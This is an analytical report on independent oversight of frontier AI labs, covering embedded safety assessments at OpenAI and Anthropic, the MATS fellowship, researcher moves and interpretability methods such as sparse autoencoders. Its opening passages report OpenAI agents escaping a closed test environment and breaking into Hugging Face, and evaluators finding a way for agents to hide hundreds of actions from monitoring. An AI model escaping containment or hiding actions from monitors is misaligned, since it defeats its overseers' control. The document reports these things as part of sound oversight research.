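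An incident in July 2026 made these arguments much more prominent. During cybersecurity tests, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. According to Apollo, tests of a final model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit investigated. Mother Jones reports that they spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material to review that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they considered much worse than a person's.

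Meanwhile, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, tested a more thorough arrangement at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. Each sent one researcher, who could examine internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws in its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. The groups could not independently reveal what OpenAI had removed.

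In September, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same level of access as employees. On 12 September, Altman promised that OpenAI would also give them "employee-like access". *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by 22 September OpenAI had published seven principles for such work, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is normal in computer security, where early publication can help attackers, but it also gives the company some control over when bad news appears.

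### The embedded assessments at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments on 16 November 2026, with four groups working on different subjects. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe their terms in the most detail. The table shows each group's main terms.

| | Apollo Research | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
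|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether models try to undermine their safeguards, and whether anyone would notice | Monitoring training runs and correcting unwanted behaviour | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Length | Four months, with six staff | No length stated | One training run; a second assessment is under discussion | Six weeks from early December, with a follow-up planned for early 2027 |
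| Access | Selected models, earlier checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, including model internals | Checkpoints, records of training and tests, and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models with their raw written reasoning, plus selected tests and transcripts |
| Intended readers | OpenAI and the public | Mainly OpenAI's researchers | OpenAI and the public | OpenAI, its oversight committee and the public |
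| Publication | Two reports | Some findings as the work progresses | Findings, after OpenAI's review | One report, with nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Redactions | Confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable | Confidential information | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Conflicts of interest | OpenAI's disclosure and cooling-off rules | OpenAI's disclosure and cooling-off rules | OpenAI's disclosure and cooling-off rules | The same rules; OpenAI also screens staff for conflicts |

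The last row refers to protocols that OpenAI applies to embedded assessments in general. Cooling-off periods typically require people to wait before taking a job where they could use what they have learned. Labs worry that an assessor might take secrets to a rival. The rules could also protect the assessment, since a researcher who hopes to join OpenAI soon may hesitate to criticise the company.

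Apollo and Transluce can say publicly how redactions affected their conclusions, which METR and Redwood could not do in the summer. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused, and will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It takes no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI supplies the computing, equipment and office space. These terms make it harder for OpenAI to hide a problem without anyone knowing that something is missing.

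OpenAI controls conversations with staff more tightly. It chooses the employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Only Goodfire's task explicitly involves analysing what happens inside a model. The other groups study behaviour, records or the quality of tests, which matter for safety but are not interpretability in the strict sense. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as calling its own researchers the "primary audience" for the work of Goodfire, a company OpenAI had considered buying. The arrangement may well help OpenAI train safer models, but the rest of the field will learn only what Goodfire publishes, and university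 researchers cannot check the work because outsiders cannot examine the same models.

### Disputes over employee-like access

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to staff. None of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where employees discuss their work. Von Arx said interviews matter because employees tell outsiders what they have missed (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*).

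Critics also object to what OpenAI agreed to have assessed. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour and wanted to analyse internal incidents, but its first assessment covers one training run. TheZvi points out that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Mother Jones says a truly independent investigation would not let the company decide so much of what is investigated. Mother Jones's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, which is a reason for caution, but the terms the assessors published support much of the criticism.

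OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in the Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. All three regard the new terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators, called the September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. Mikita Balesni recalled watching outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer. The three have reason to resent OpenAI, but they also know better than almost anyone else who has commented how it treats outside investigators. Their dismissal may make other employees less willing to talk to assessors.

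OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also linked the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

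OpenAI is right that some limits are reasonable, since a company cannot let visitors copy its code and four groups could hardly study everything in a few weeks. But those reasons do not explain why Altman promised so much more two months earlier. Apollo has said that OpenAI narrowed the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale said that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. The public would still learn something from an inconclusive assessment, provided that people do not mistake it for a finding that nothing is wrong.

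### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic's work with METR shows what a lab can offer when it is more willing to open its records. METR had about 11 weeks of access between mid-August and late October 2026 to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic shared benchmark scores for unreleased models and estimates of future progress, and let METR interview its researchers. METR takes no payment for such work, although labs give it free use of their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

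METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi explains that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the rate of progress had not changed apart from one jump. The scores of the unreleased models made that argument much harder to defend. Internal data could also change the conclusions of interpretability research if a lab's newest models worked differently inside from any that outsiders could download.

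Readers cannot check much of METR's reasoning. Anthropic removed some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk, including its analysis of what might slow progress down. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to verify. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies accelerate too. The second reason is serious, because publishing ways to speed up AI development could increase the risk METR was investigating. But the redactions also mean that outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement, and METR's researchers disagreed among themselves about some of the evidence.

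McCandlish said that this project was separate from Anthropic's September pledge and had begun well before it, so it does not show that Anthropic has kept the pledge. In November, TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* noted that the idea of embedded evaluators had come from Anthropic but OpenAI seemed to be the first to act on it. By then, Anthropic had made the stronger promise and given METR unusually broad data for one question, while OpenAI had signed agreements with more groups on narrower terms. Neither company had given outside interpretability researchers general access to the activations of its newest models.

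### What a lab can take back

A change of priorities at a frontier lab would affect these kinds of access very differently.

| Access | What researchers can do with it | After a lab changes its mind |
|---|---|---|
| Weights they have downloaded | Read and change every activation, and repeat one another's experiments | They keep the model, which slowly becomes outdated |
| Published tools such as Gemma Scope | Study features without training their own SAEs | They keep the tools, but may get none for newer models |
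| An embedded assessment | Examine selected unreleased models and records | The lab can refuse further access or decline to renew |
| Findings from an assessment | Learn from what the assessors published | Published findings remain, but redacted evidence stays with the lab |

The sceptics' claim that d is close to 1 in the exposure formula is right for embedded assessments, since a lab can stop all such work at that lab, but wrong for research on downloaded models, at least in the short term. Suppose an outside group runs a quarter of its projects inside a lab and the rest on open-weight models. If the lab ended the agreement, the group would lose that quarter immediately but could continue the other projects for years. A group that worked only inside the lab would lose all its projects, even if donors kept paying all its salaries.

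Most outside research uses models that researchers can keep, which is safer than depending on a lab for access. Embedded assessments are still worth researchers' time because they can answer questions about the most capable models that nobody can answer with Llama or Kimi. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a follow-up assessment, which Transluce hopes to begin in early 2027, but neither has committed to it. OpenAI also decides whether to grant each request for more access. Longer contracts with a fixed list of models and records would make access more dependable, as would a law requiring it. Until then, an outside group that wants its research to continue if a lab withdraws access should develop its methods on models it can keep, and use time inside a lab to test whether those methods work there.

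## Where trained researchers go: MATS and similar programmes

Outside groups also need trained interpretability researchers. Some train in university groups and others through short fellowships, of which MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) is probably the largest in AI safety. Supporters think each group of fellows adds researchers who could continue the work if a lab lost interest in it. Sceptics reply that labs supply many of the mentors and pay the highest salaries, so the programme may mainly train future lab employees.

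Both could be partly right. As an invented example, suppose the field has 300 researchers, half of them at labs, and half of the outside work depends on the labs. A programme then trains 60 more people, and the labs later cut their interpretability work by 40%.

| | Researchers before the cut | Labs' share | Researchers after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training programme | 300 | 50% | 210 |
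| 60 more, of whom 40 join labs | 360 | 53% | 250 |
| 60 more, of whom 20 join labs | 360 | 47% | 254 |

The programme raises the labs' share only if more than half of its fellows join them. Even then, the field has 40 more researchers after the cut than it would have without the programme. In this example, where the fellows go matters much less than whether they would have entered the field anyway. If the labs would have found and trained the same 40 people themselves, the programme adds only the other 20.

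### How MATS works

MATS chooses fellows mainly to suit its mentors. About 2,200 people applied for the summer of 2026, and about 120 received offers. MATS describes three stages:

1. A language model removed applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard.
2. Language models scored the remaining applicants, and about 600 went on to the next stage.
3. These applicants chose particular mentors, whose teams ranked them.

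For experimental research, which includes most interpretability, the score in the second stage was

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills.

Machine learning engineering made up 50% of the technical score, other software engineering 30% and mathematics 20%. MATS multiplied the research score by 1 if an applicant's experience was directly relevant, by 0.85 if it came from a neighbouring subject, and by 0.6 if it came from a distant one.

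Suppose an applicant gets 8 out of 10 for directly relevant research, 7 for technical skills and 6 for soft skills. The total is 4 + 2.45 + 0.9, or 7.35. An applicant from a distant field with the same marks gets 5.75. MATS says it wants people whom other routes into the field miss, but this rule favours people who are already close to it, some of whom would probably have entered AI safety without help.

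Mentors can set their own tests. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind asks applicants to spend ten hours on a small interpretability project and present what they find, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview with MATS co-director Ryan Kidd.

MATS consults a committee of 20 to 40 senior researchers, strategists and heads of organisations when choosing mentors. The mentors come from the three main frontier labs, the UK AI Security Institute, Redwood Research, METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. When asked about interpretability, Kidd named Nanda and people from Timaeus, Goodfire and Simplex, a research group that MATS alumni helped to found. MATS could therefore keep teaching interpretability if Google DeepMind's researchers stopped mentoring, though it would lose Nanda, one of its best-known teachers.

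Lee Sharkey, one of the mentors from Goodfire, asks for projects that draw on parameter decomposition or related ideas (MATS, *Lee Sharkey*), so his fellows can learn a method that no frontier lab developed. He doesn't assign topics, because he thinks people do better research when they want to do it.

The main programme lasts 12 weeks. MATS gives fellows $1,250 a week for living expenses and $2,000 a week for computing, or $15,000 and $24,000 over the programme. It also provides meals, an office, a research manager, and housing or money for housing. The computing budget was $12,000 in early 2026, and Kidd said that most fellows spent far less than that. Fellows can apply for another 6 to 12 months of paid research, and MATS accepts more than 80% of them. For autumn 2026, MATS shortened the programme to 10 weeks, moved to three programmes a year and added a track for people who want to start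 organisations.

MATS is a charity that does not employ its fellows, and a third party pays their stipends. In winter 2023–24 the third party was AI Safety Support, and MATS took fewer fellows than its mentors wanted because it was short of money. Donors' enthusiasm for the mentors also affected how much MATS could raise. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, has recommended MATS for money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor was an early investor in Anthropic. Labenz has also donated to MATS, and MATS sponsors his podcast, so his interview about MATS was a friendly one.

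A lab's decision to cut interpretability research would probably not affect most of this money, but a collapse in AI share prices might. MATS also accepts donated credits for using companies' models, and it could lose those credits more easily.

Interpretability's share of the work at MATS has fallen. In winter 2023–24, 52% of fellows' presentations featured interpretability, and MATS decided that its research was too concentrated on one subject. By January 2026, according to Kidd, interpretability made up 26% of the programme, just behind evaluations at 27%. The two figures measure slightly different things, but the fall is too large for that difference to explain all of it.

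The number of fellows working on interpretability may hardly have changed, because the programme has grown. If 52% of the 63 fellows in winter 2023–24 worked on interpretability, that was about 33 people. If 26% of the 120 places in summer 2026 went to it, that was about 31. With three programmes a year, MATS may now train more interpretability researchers than before.

### Where the alumni work

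MATS said in early 2026 that it had trained 446 fellows, that about 80% of alumni worked directly in AI safety or security, and that around 10% had co-founded organisations in the field. An earlier MATS advertisement gave the same percentages, but only for people who had finished before 2025. Those people had more time to find work, so the share among all 446 may have been lower. The latest MATS figures are 631 participants and 75% of alumni working in AI alignment, transparency or security. The percentage may have fallen only because many recent fellows are still looking for jobs.

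These percentages combine people who work at labs with people who work outside them. MATS names many of the employers but does not appear to publish how many alumni are in each group.

| Kind of employer | Employers that MATS names | One alumnus |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | Nina Panickssery joined Anthropic after writing a paper on steering a Llama model |
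| Nonprofits | EleutherAI, FAR.AI, METR, Redwood Research | Jesse Hoogland runs Timaeus |
| Other companies | Goodfire, Apollo Research, Haize Labs | Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo |
| Government | UK AI Security Institute | Joseph Bloom heads its model transparency work |
| Universities | Groups at Berkeley, New York University and Northeastern, and Mila in Montreal | Johannes Treutlein began a doctorate at Berkeley and has worked at Anthropic since 2024 |

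Evan Hubinger, now at Anthropic, mentored four of these five people. Two of them joined Anthropic, while Hoogland and Hobbhahn went on to lead independent organisations. MATS chose these alumni to advertise the programme, so they are not a fair sample, but they show that a mentor with ties to a lab can help train people who later compete with it for staff.

Among fellows who stayed on after the spring 2024 programme, MATS found that 61% were working full-time on AI safety within five months of finishing. A third were doing independent research, 22% were studying for doctorates, 6% worked at technical safety organisations, 6% were building their skills in other industry jobs, and 17% had no job. Most had hoped to join a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of any of them doing so.

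This is evidence against the idea that MATS simply supplies labs with staff, although the fellows' plans support the sceptics' view. The group was also very small. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 18, where one person is 6%. Some of these fellows may have joined labs later, as Treutlein did after starting a doctorate.

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies, of which the analysis covers 106. MATS does not give a response rate, but it had about 450 alumni at the time, so roughly 27% replied if it wrote to all of them. Alumni with good jobs in the field were probably more likely to reply. The analysis is inconsistent about employers, so it can't be used to work out how many alumni work at frontier labs.

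The survey is more useful on how MATS helped people. Thirty-two respondents mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills let the field do more research. A better CV or reference may only decide which of two capable applicants gets a job, though it can also help an employer notice someone they would otherwise have missed.

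### Organisations that alumni founded

Alumni who start organisations also create jobs for other researchers. Alumni have co-founded Apollo Research, Timaeus, Simplex and Leap Labs, all of which have worked on interpretability. A fellow in the spring 2024 follow-up co-founded Decode Research, which runs the Neuronpedia website.

Hobbhahn says on the MATS website that "Apollo almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". He thinks founders need to know and trust one another, and the programme let future colleagues see each other's work before they committed to anything. This is one founder's guess about what would otherwise have happened, and MATS uses it as advertising. But he describes a specific benefit that would be hard to get for someone working alone, or for someone in a lab they didn't want to leave.

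Apollo later moved away from interpretability, so a new organisation does not always add permanently to the field. Timaeus is a better example of how one can contribute. While at MATS, Hoogland became interested in how models develop during training, helped to organise conferences on the subject, and now runs Timaeus, which studies it. If a lab dropped this kind of research, Timaeus could, with enough money, hire some of the people who left.

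### Fellowships that labs run themselves

Anthropic's fellowship depends on the company's staff and budget, so it would probably stop training interpretability researchers if Anthropic closed its interpretability team. MATS, a charity, might lose some mentors, but it could invite people at Goodfire or Timaeus to replace them.

The Anthropic fellowship is also harder to get into. Kidd thought it accepted about 2% of applicants, and said MATS accepted 4% to 5% of everyone who filled in the first form, or about 7% of those who went on to apply to particular mentors. A fellowship inside a lab lets the company assess possible employees over a long period, and MATS gives the same opportunity to every organisation that supplies a mentor, including small nonprofits that could not run their own programme.

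Principles of Intelligence, formerly PIBBSS, is less closely tied to the labs. Kidd described it as using money from Coefficient Giving to support more speculative research on interpretability and on how AI systems pursue goals. It therefore depends on a large donor rather than a lab.

### Pay and the shortage of experienced staff

Pay is a strong reason to choose a lab after a fellowship. The FAR.AI and METR figures below are Kidd's estimates from January 2026, and those for Goodfire and Anthropic come from job advertisements.

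| Employer | Annual pay |
|---|---|
| MATS fellowship | $65,000 at the weekly rate, plus housing and meals |
| FAR.AI | $100,000 to $170,000 for research scientists |
| Goodfire | $200,000 to $400,000 |
| METR | More than $300,000 for most roles |
| Anthropic | $350,000 to $850,000 |

METR pays nearly as much as the bottom of Anthropic's range, so a nonprofit with generous donors can compete for junior staff, though it can't offer shares. Kidd guessed, without private data, that experienced safety researchers at the labs earned over a million dollars a year.

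Access to the newest models may draw interpretability researchers to the labs less than it draws other safety researchers. Kidd thinks interpretability researchers can do excellent work on models such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama, whereas some other kinds of safety research need stronger systems.

Some applicants cannot get hired by either a lab or a nonprofit. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that very selective hiring was keeping promising people out of the field, and that AI was making the problem worse by raising the standard human researchers have to meet. Kidd said that employers had money and vacancies but wanted people who could soon lead projects and manage others.

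If a lab made cuts, the people who left would often have the experience that outside groups struggle to find, so those groups might hire them quickly. The share of dropped work that outside institutions take up (a in the exposure formula) could then be well above zero. But the groups would still need money for salaries, and they might hire fewer new fellows for a while.

Labs may also be growing faster than nonprofits. Kidd said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling each year and the nonprofit FAR.AI was doubling. If labs and outside groups started with equal numbers of researchers and grew at those rates, the labs would have 60% of the researchers after one year and 69% after two. But those rates are for one team and one nonprofit, neither of which works only on interpretability, and Kidd put the growth of the whole AI safety field at about 25% a year. Still, the labs' share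 could rise even if a training programme sent half its fellows to independent groups.

### Movement in both directions

Researchers move both ways between labs and independent institutions. For example, McGrath and Cammarata left labs for Goodfire, while Marks and Heimersheim left independent groups for labs. Funders also lose staff to labs. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) described leaving the field's largest donor after almost seven years to help design Claude's character.

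In September 2026, Joe Benton announced a move from Anthropic's safety team to METR. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) argued that competition makes every frontier company spend too little on safety, and that the public needs independent checks because a company could lose control of its systems without anyone outside knowing. *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (Rai, 2026) described Benton as one of a growing number of prominent researchers who had left labs over such concerns. The press is much more likely to report a resignation in protest than a fellow joining Google DeepMind, so news stories probably exaggerate how often researchers leave the labs.

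Leaving a lab can also be expensive. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, and Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions by leaving Anthropic. Shares may make leaving easier once employees can sell them, because a researcher with several million dollars can afford to work for a nonprofit's salary. Many of Anthropic's staff will reach that point in spring 2027.

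### Bengio's call to leave the labs

On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, publicly asked safety-minded researchers to leave frontier companies. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he wrote that the companies' safety work was not slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicted with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He acknowledged real reasons to stay, above all access to far more information and resources than outsiders have, and said he was not judging those who stayed.

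Bengio invited readers to join LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in Montreal in 2025, or others like it. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work, but he said such groups still lacked time and people. So he was recruiting as well as giving moral advice, but LawZero's public funding partly answers the usual objection that researchers who leave the labs have nowhere to go.

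No frontier lab appears to have published a direct reply. The main opposing argument comes from a wider dispute about quitting. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, opposes telling every safety-minded employee to resign regardless of their job or what other companies do. As thezvi explains in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander thinks a global pause in AI development would be best but probably won't happen. Without one, he thinks the outcome will depend on companies that take safety seriously, and they will need staff who care about it. Benton reported a similar view among former colleagues, who feared that less conscientious people would replace them.

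Thezvi agrees that a pause may fail and calls this Alexander's strongest point, but rejects his conclusion. Thezvi argues that people who quit and raise the alarm make a pause more likely, and that a moderate number of resignations might not harm safety inside the companies at all. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin suggests that both staying and leaving can work, because companies worry about losing talent and employees who object from inside therefore have more influence if some of their colleagues have already quit.

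This dispute is about safety staff in general. Interpretability researchers have a particular reason to stay, because an audit like Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 needs someone inside the lab with access to the model. Most research on general methods, however, can continue outside the labs.

Resignations would protect the field only slightly against a later cut. In the example of 300 researchers, suppose 30 move from labs to outside groups, half of whose work still depends on the labs. After a 40% cut, the field would have 216 researchers instead of 210, whereas training 60 new people added at least 40. Bengio's proposal would help more if the researchers joined groups that did not rely on labs, such as government-funded ones. If all the outside work were independent, the same 30 moves would save 12 researchers instead of 6.

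### How MATS could measure its effect

A better survey would follow every fellow in each cohort, including those who don't reply, since many people list their employers publicly. It would record what kind of employer each person had after one, three and five years, whether they still worked on interpretability, and who funded their work. Without the funding source, a university researcher on a lab's grant would look as secure as a colleague with public funding.

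MATS would also have to estimate what its fellows would have done without it. When it asked the winter 2023–24 group, 24% said they would have done alignment research without a mentor, 13% said they would have done it with one, and 21% said they would have worked on something else at a technology company. Many fellows would have worked on alignment anyway, at least for that winter, but their answers can't show who would still have been in the field years later.

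Rejected applicants are a better comparison group. MATS could compare people just above the cutoff for its final stage with people just below it, who should be similar in most other ways. But most people above the cutoff don't get a place either. Suppose 10% of them do, and that attending MATS raises a person's chance of working in independent interpretability by 20 percentage points. The two groups would differ by only 2 points. With 100 people in each group, and about 30% of them in such jobs, chance alone would often produce a difference of 6 or 7 points.

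It would be more informative to compare the last applicants to receive offers with those at the top of the waiting list who never got one. Almost everyone in the first group would have attended, so a 20-point effect would show up as a difference of nearly 20 points. MATS already has the rankings and could combine several years' worth to get a large enough sample.

Even that comparison would measure only how many researchers MATS adds outside the labs. To learn how they would cope with a cut, someone would have to wait until a lab reduced its interpretability team, then count how many of its former staff, and how many MATS alumni elsewhere, were still doing interpretability a year later.

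## Whether independent groups choose different research questions

Training more people outside the labs does less to reduce the field's dependence on the labs if most of those people work on the same questions as the labs. An outside group can have its own donors and its own copy of an open-weight model, and still drop a method as soon as a well-known lab does. Sceptics expect outside groups to follow the labs in this way, because these groups so often cite the labs' papers and use their tools.

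One way to judge whether independent groups choose different research questions is to look at who started a line of research, who found its faults, and who continued it after the labs lost interest. The histories of SAEs, parameter decomposition and the study of individual neurons differ considerably on these points.

### Where sparse autoencoders came from

Two groups published papers on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for language models within three weeks of each other in the autumn of 2023, and the group outside the frontier labs published first. Hoagy Cunningham and four co-authors, who had ties to EleutherAI, MATS and Apollo Research, tried the method on EleutherAI's Pythia models. One of the five, Lee Sharkey, had tested the idea on toy data with colleagues at the startup Conjecture in 2022. In October, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and 22 others, 2023) described how Anthropic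 had used an SAE to extract features from a one-layer model.

Anthropic's version became better known, but in a later essay on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, Chris Olah credited Cunningham's paper, along with papers from the labs, with "very significant progress". Cunningham later joined Anthropic and worked on applying SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet.

Both 2023 papers used much the same design. The SAE works out its feature strengths, z, from a model's activations, h:

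z = ReLU(Eh + e)

ReLU replaces any negative number with zero, so most features are off for any one text. The SAE learns E and e together with its patterns, D, and its offset, b. Both papers penalised the sum of the feature strengths, so training minimised this loss:

loss = ‖h − b − Dz‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The second term trains the SAE to underestimate the strengths of features. Suppose the activations are (2, 1, 1), the sum of the "cat" pattern (1, 1, 0) and the "chair" pattern (1, 0, 1), and λ is 1. The correct strengths of 1 and 1 give a loss of 2. If the SAE shrinks both strengths to 0.83, it reconstructs the activations slightly less accurately, but the loss falls to 1.83.

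The same term can also make the SAE miss a feature. Suppose a model represents "animal" as (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) when the animal is a cat, so that a text about cats gives (1, 1). Reporting both features adds a penalty of 2λ. A single "cat" feature that points halfway between them can represent the same text with a strength of 1.41, which reduces the penalty to 1.41λ. The SAE then tends to leave "animal" off for cats, so a researcher who uses that feature to find texts about animals will miss those about cats. David Chanin, then a doctoral student at University College London, and colleagues named this problem feature absorption in 2024.

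Labs and outsiders both worked on these faults. OpenAI developed an SAE that allows a fixed number of features for each token, so it no longer needs to penalise feature strength. Researchers whom Neel Nanda mentored through MATS then relaxed the limit so that a complicated token can use more features than a simple one. Neither side clearly led in this case, though lab staff often mentored the outside researchers.

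### What AxBench tested

The best-known outside criticism of SAEs came from Stanford, where Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues published AxBench in January 2025. AxBench tests methods that detect or steer concepts in a language model. The team took 500 concepts from the labels of SAE features that Google DeepMind had released for its Gemma 2 models, and had a language model write texts with and without each concept.

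In the detection test, a method has to give the texts that contain a concept higher scores than the others. In the steering test, it has to make the model bring the concept into its answer to an unrelated request. A language model marks each answer from 0 to 2 on whether the concept is there (a), whether the answer does what the user asked (b) and whether it is fluent (c). The overall mark is

3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c),

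or zero if any of the three marks is zero. An answer with marks of 2, 1 and 2 gets 1.5. If a researcher steers so hard that the model only repeats "Golden Gate Bridge", the answer might get 2 for the concept but 0 for everything else, and so 0 overall.

Asking the model to mention the concept worked best for steering. For detection, one of the best methods was to average the activations for texts with the concept and subtract the average for texts without it. SAEs were not competitive at either task. The result became a standing joke in the field. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary on some rap lyrics about interpretability on a Stanford website, explains one line as a reference to SAEs losing to "even simple baselines" on AxBench.

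The comparison put SAEs at some disadvantage, because the simple detection methods learned from labelled examples and the SAEs did not. AxBench also picked each SAE feature by its automatic label, so a wrong label counted against SAEs. These labels were often wrong or vague. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a feature that researchers took to mean "God" might respond to any text that was vaguely religious or awe-inspiring, or to text with no logical connection to God. But people who use SAEs have to rely on those labels too, so the test fairly measured how useful SAEs were in practice.

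AxBench appeared about two months before Google DeepMind cut back its own SAE research. The company cited other groups' disappointing results with steering as one reason, so outside criticism probably contributed to the change. Some of the outsiders who gave up SAEs in 2025 had reached the negative conclusion before Google DeepMind did, so not all of them were following the company.

### Whether outsiders gave up sparse autoencoders

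Many researchers outside the frontier labs kept training SAEs after Google DeepMind's decision of March 2025. A list of SAEs on Neuronpedia in mid-2026 included six sets that individual researchers had trained for models released after that decision.

| Model | Researcher |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | David Chanin |
| Qwen 3.5 | David Chanin |
| Olmo 3 (7 billion parameters) | David Chanin |
| Olmo 3 (32 billion parameters) | Bartosz Cywinski |
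| Qwen3 | Adam Karvonen |
| gpt-oss | Andy Arditi |

Alibaba has also released a set, Qwen Scope, for its own models. The list shows that people still wanted SAEs for new models more than a year after a leading team had lost confidence in the method, but not how many researchers use them or whether outside work grew or shrank overall. Training an SAE for a model of ordinary size takes fairly little compute, so a release is weaker evidence of commitment than a long research project. Three of the six sets come from one researcher, who had already described one of the method's main faults.

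Goodfire's early research fits the sceptics' picture better. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* describes training an SAE on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using a large collection of chats. Goodfire later repeated Anthropic's circuit tracing, a method that replaces parts of a model with more readable ones and follows the steps between them. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* describes training 589,824 features on GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019. Repeating a lab's experiment is useful because outsiders can rarely check a result on Claude. But if Goodfire had done only this kind of work, it would have had little to offer when the labs' interests changed.

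### Parameter decomposition

An SAE describes what a model's activations contain, but not how the model's weights produced them. Parameter decomposition is an attempt to write the weights as a sum of components that each do one job, and to find which components the model needs for each input. Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun and colleagues at Apollo Research published the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in January 2025.

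The method has three aims. The components should add up to the original weights (faithfulness), the model should need as few of them as possible for each input (minimality), and each component should be as simple as possible (simplicity). Comparing four ways to split up a tiny model that doubles its first input and triples its second shows why the method needs all three.

| Components | Faithful? | Minimal? | Simple? |
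|---|---|---|---|
| One that doubles the first input, one that triples the second | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One that does both jobs | Yes | Yes | No |
| Two that each copy the first input once, one that triples the second | Yes | No, the first input needs two components | Yes |
| Only one, which doubles the first input | No | Yes | Yes |

Only the first split identifies the two jobs. In a real model, nobody knows the jobs in advance, so training has to balance the three aims against one another:

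loss = ‖W − (P₁ + P₂ + …)‖² + α × output error + β × complexity

W is the model's weights, and P₁, P₂ and so on are the components. The output error is how much the model's answers change when it runs with only the components that seem to matter for a given input. Complexity is roughly the number of separate directions that each component reads and writes, and α and β set how much the terms count relative to each other.

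The 2025 tests used toy models for which the researchers knew the right answer. One model passes five inputs through two neurons, so the inputs have to share neurons. This would make either neuron confusing to look at alone, but the method found a separate component for each input.

The first version needed a lot of computing resources and was sensitive to its settings. Each component was as large as the whole model, so a hundred components for a model with a billion parameters would have required 100 billion numbers. This version also used gradients to estimate which components mattered. Gradients estimate the effect of a small change and can be inaccurate when a component is removed entirely.

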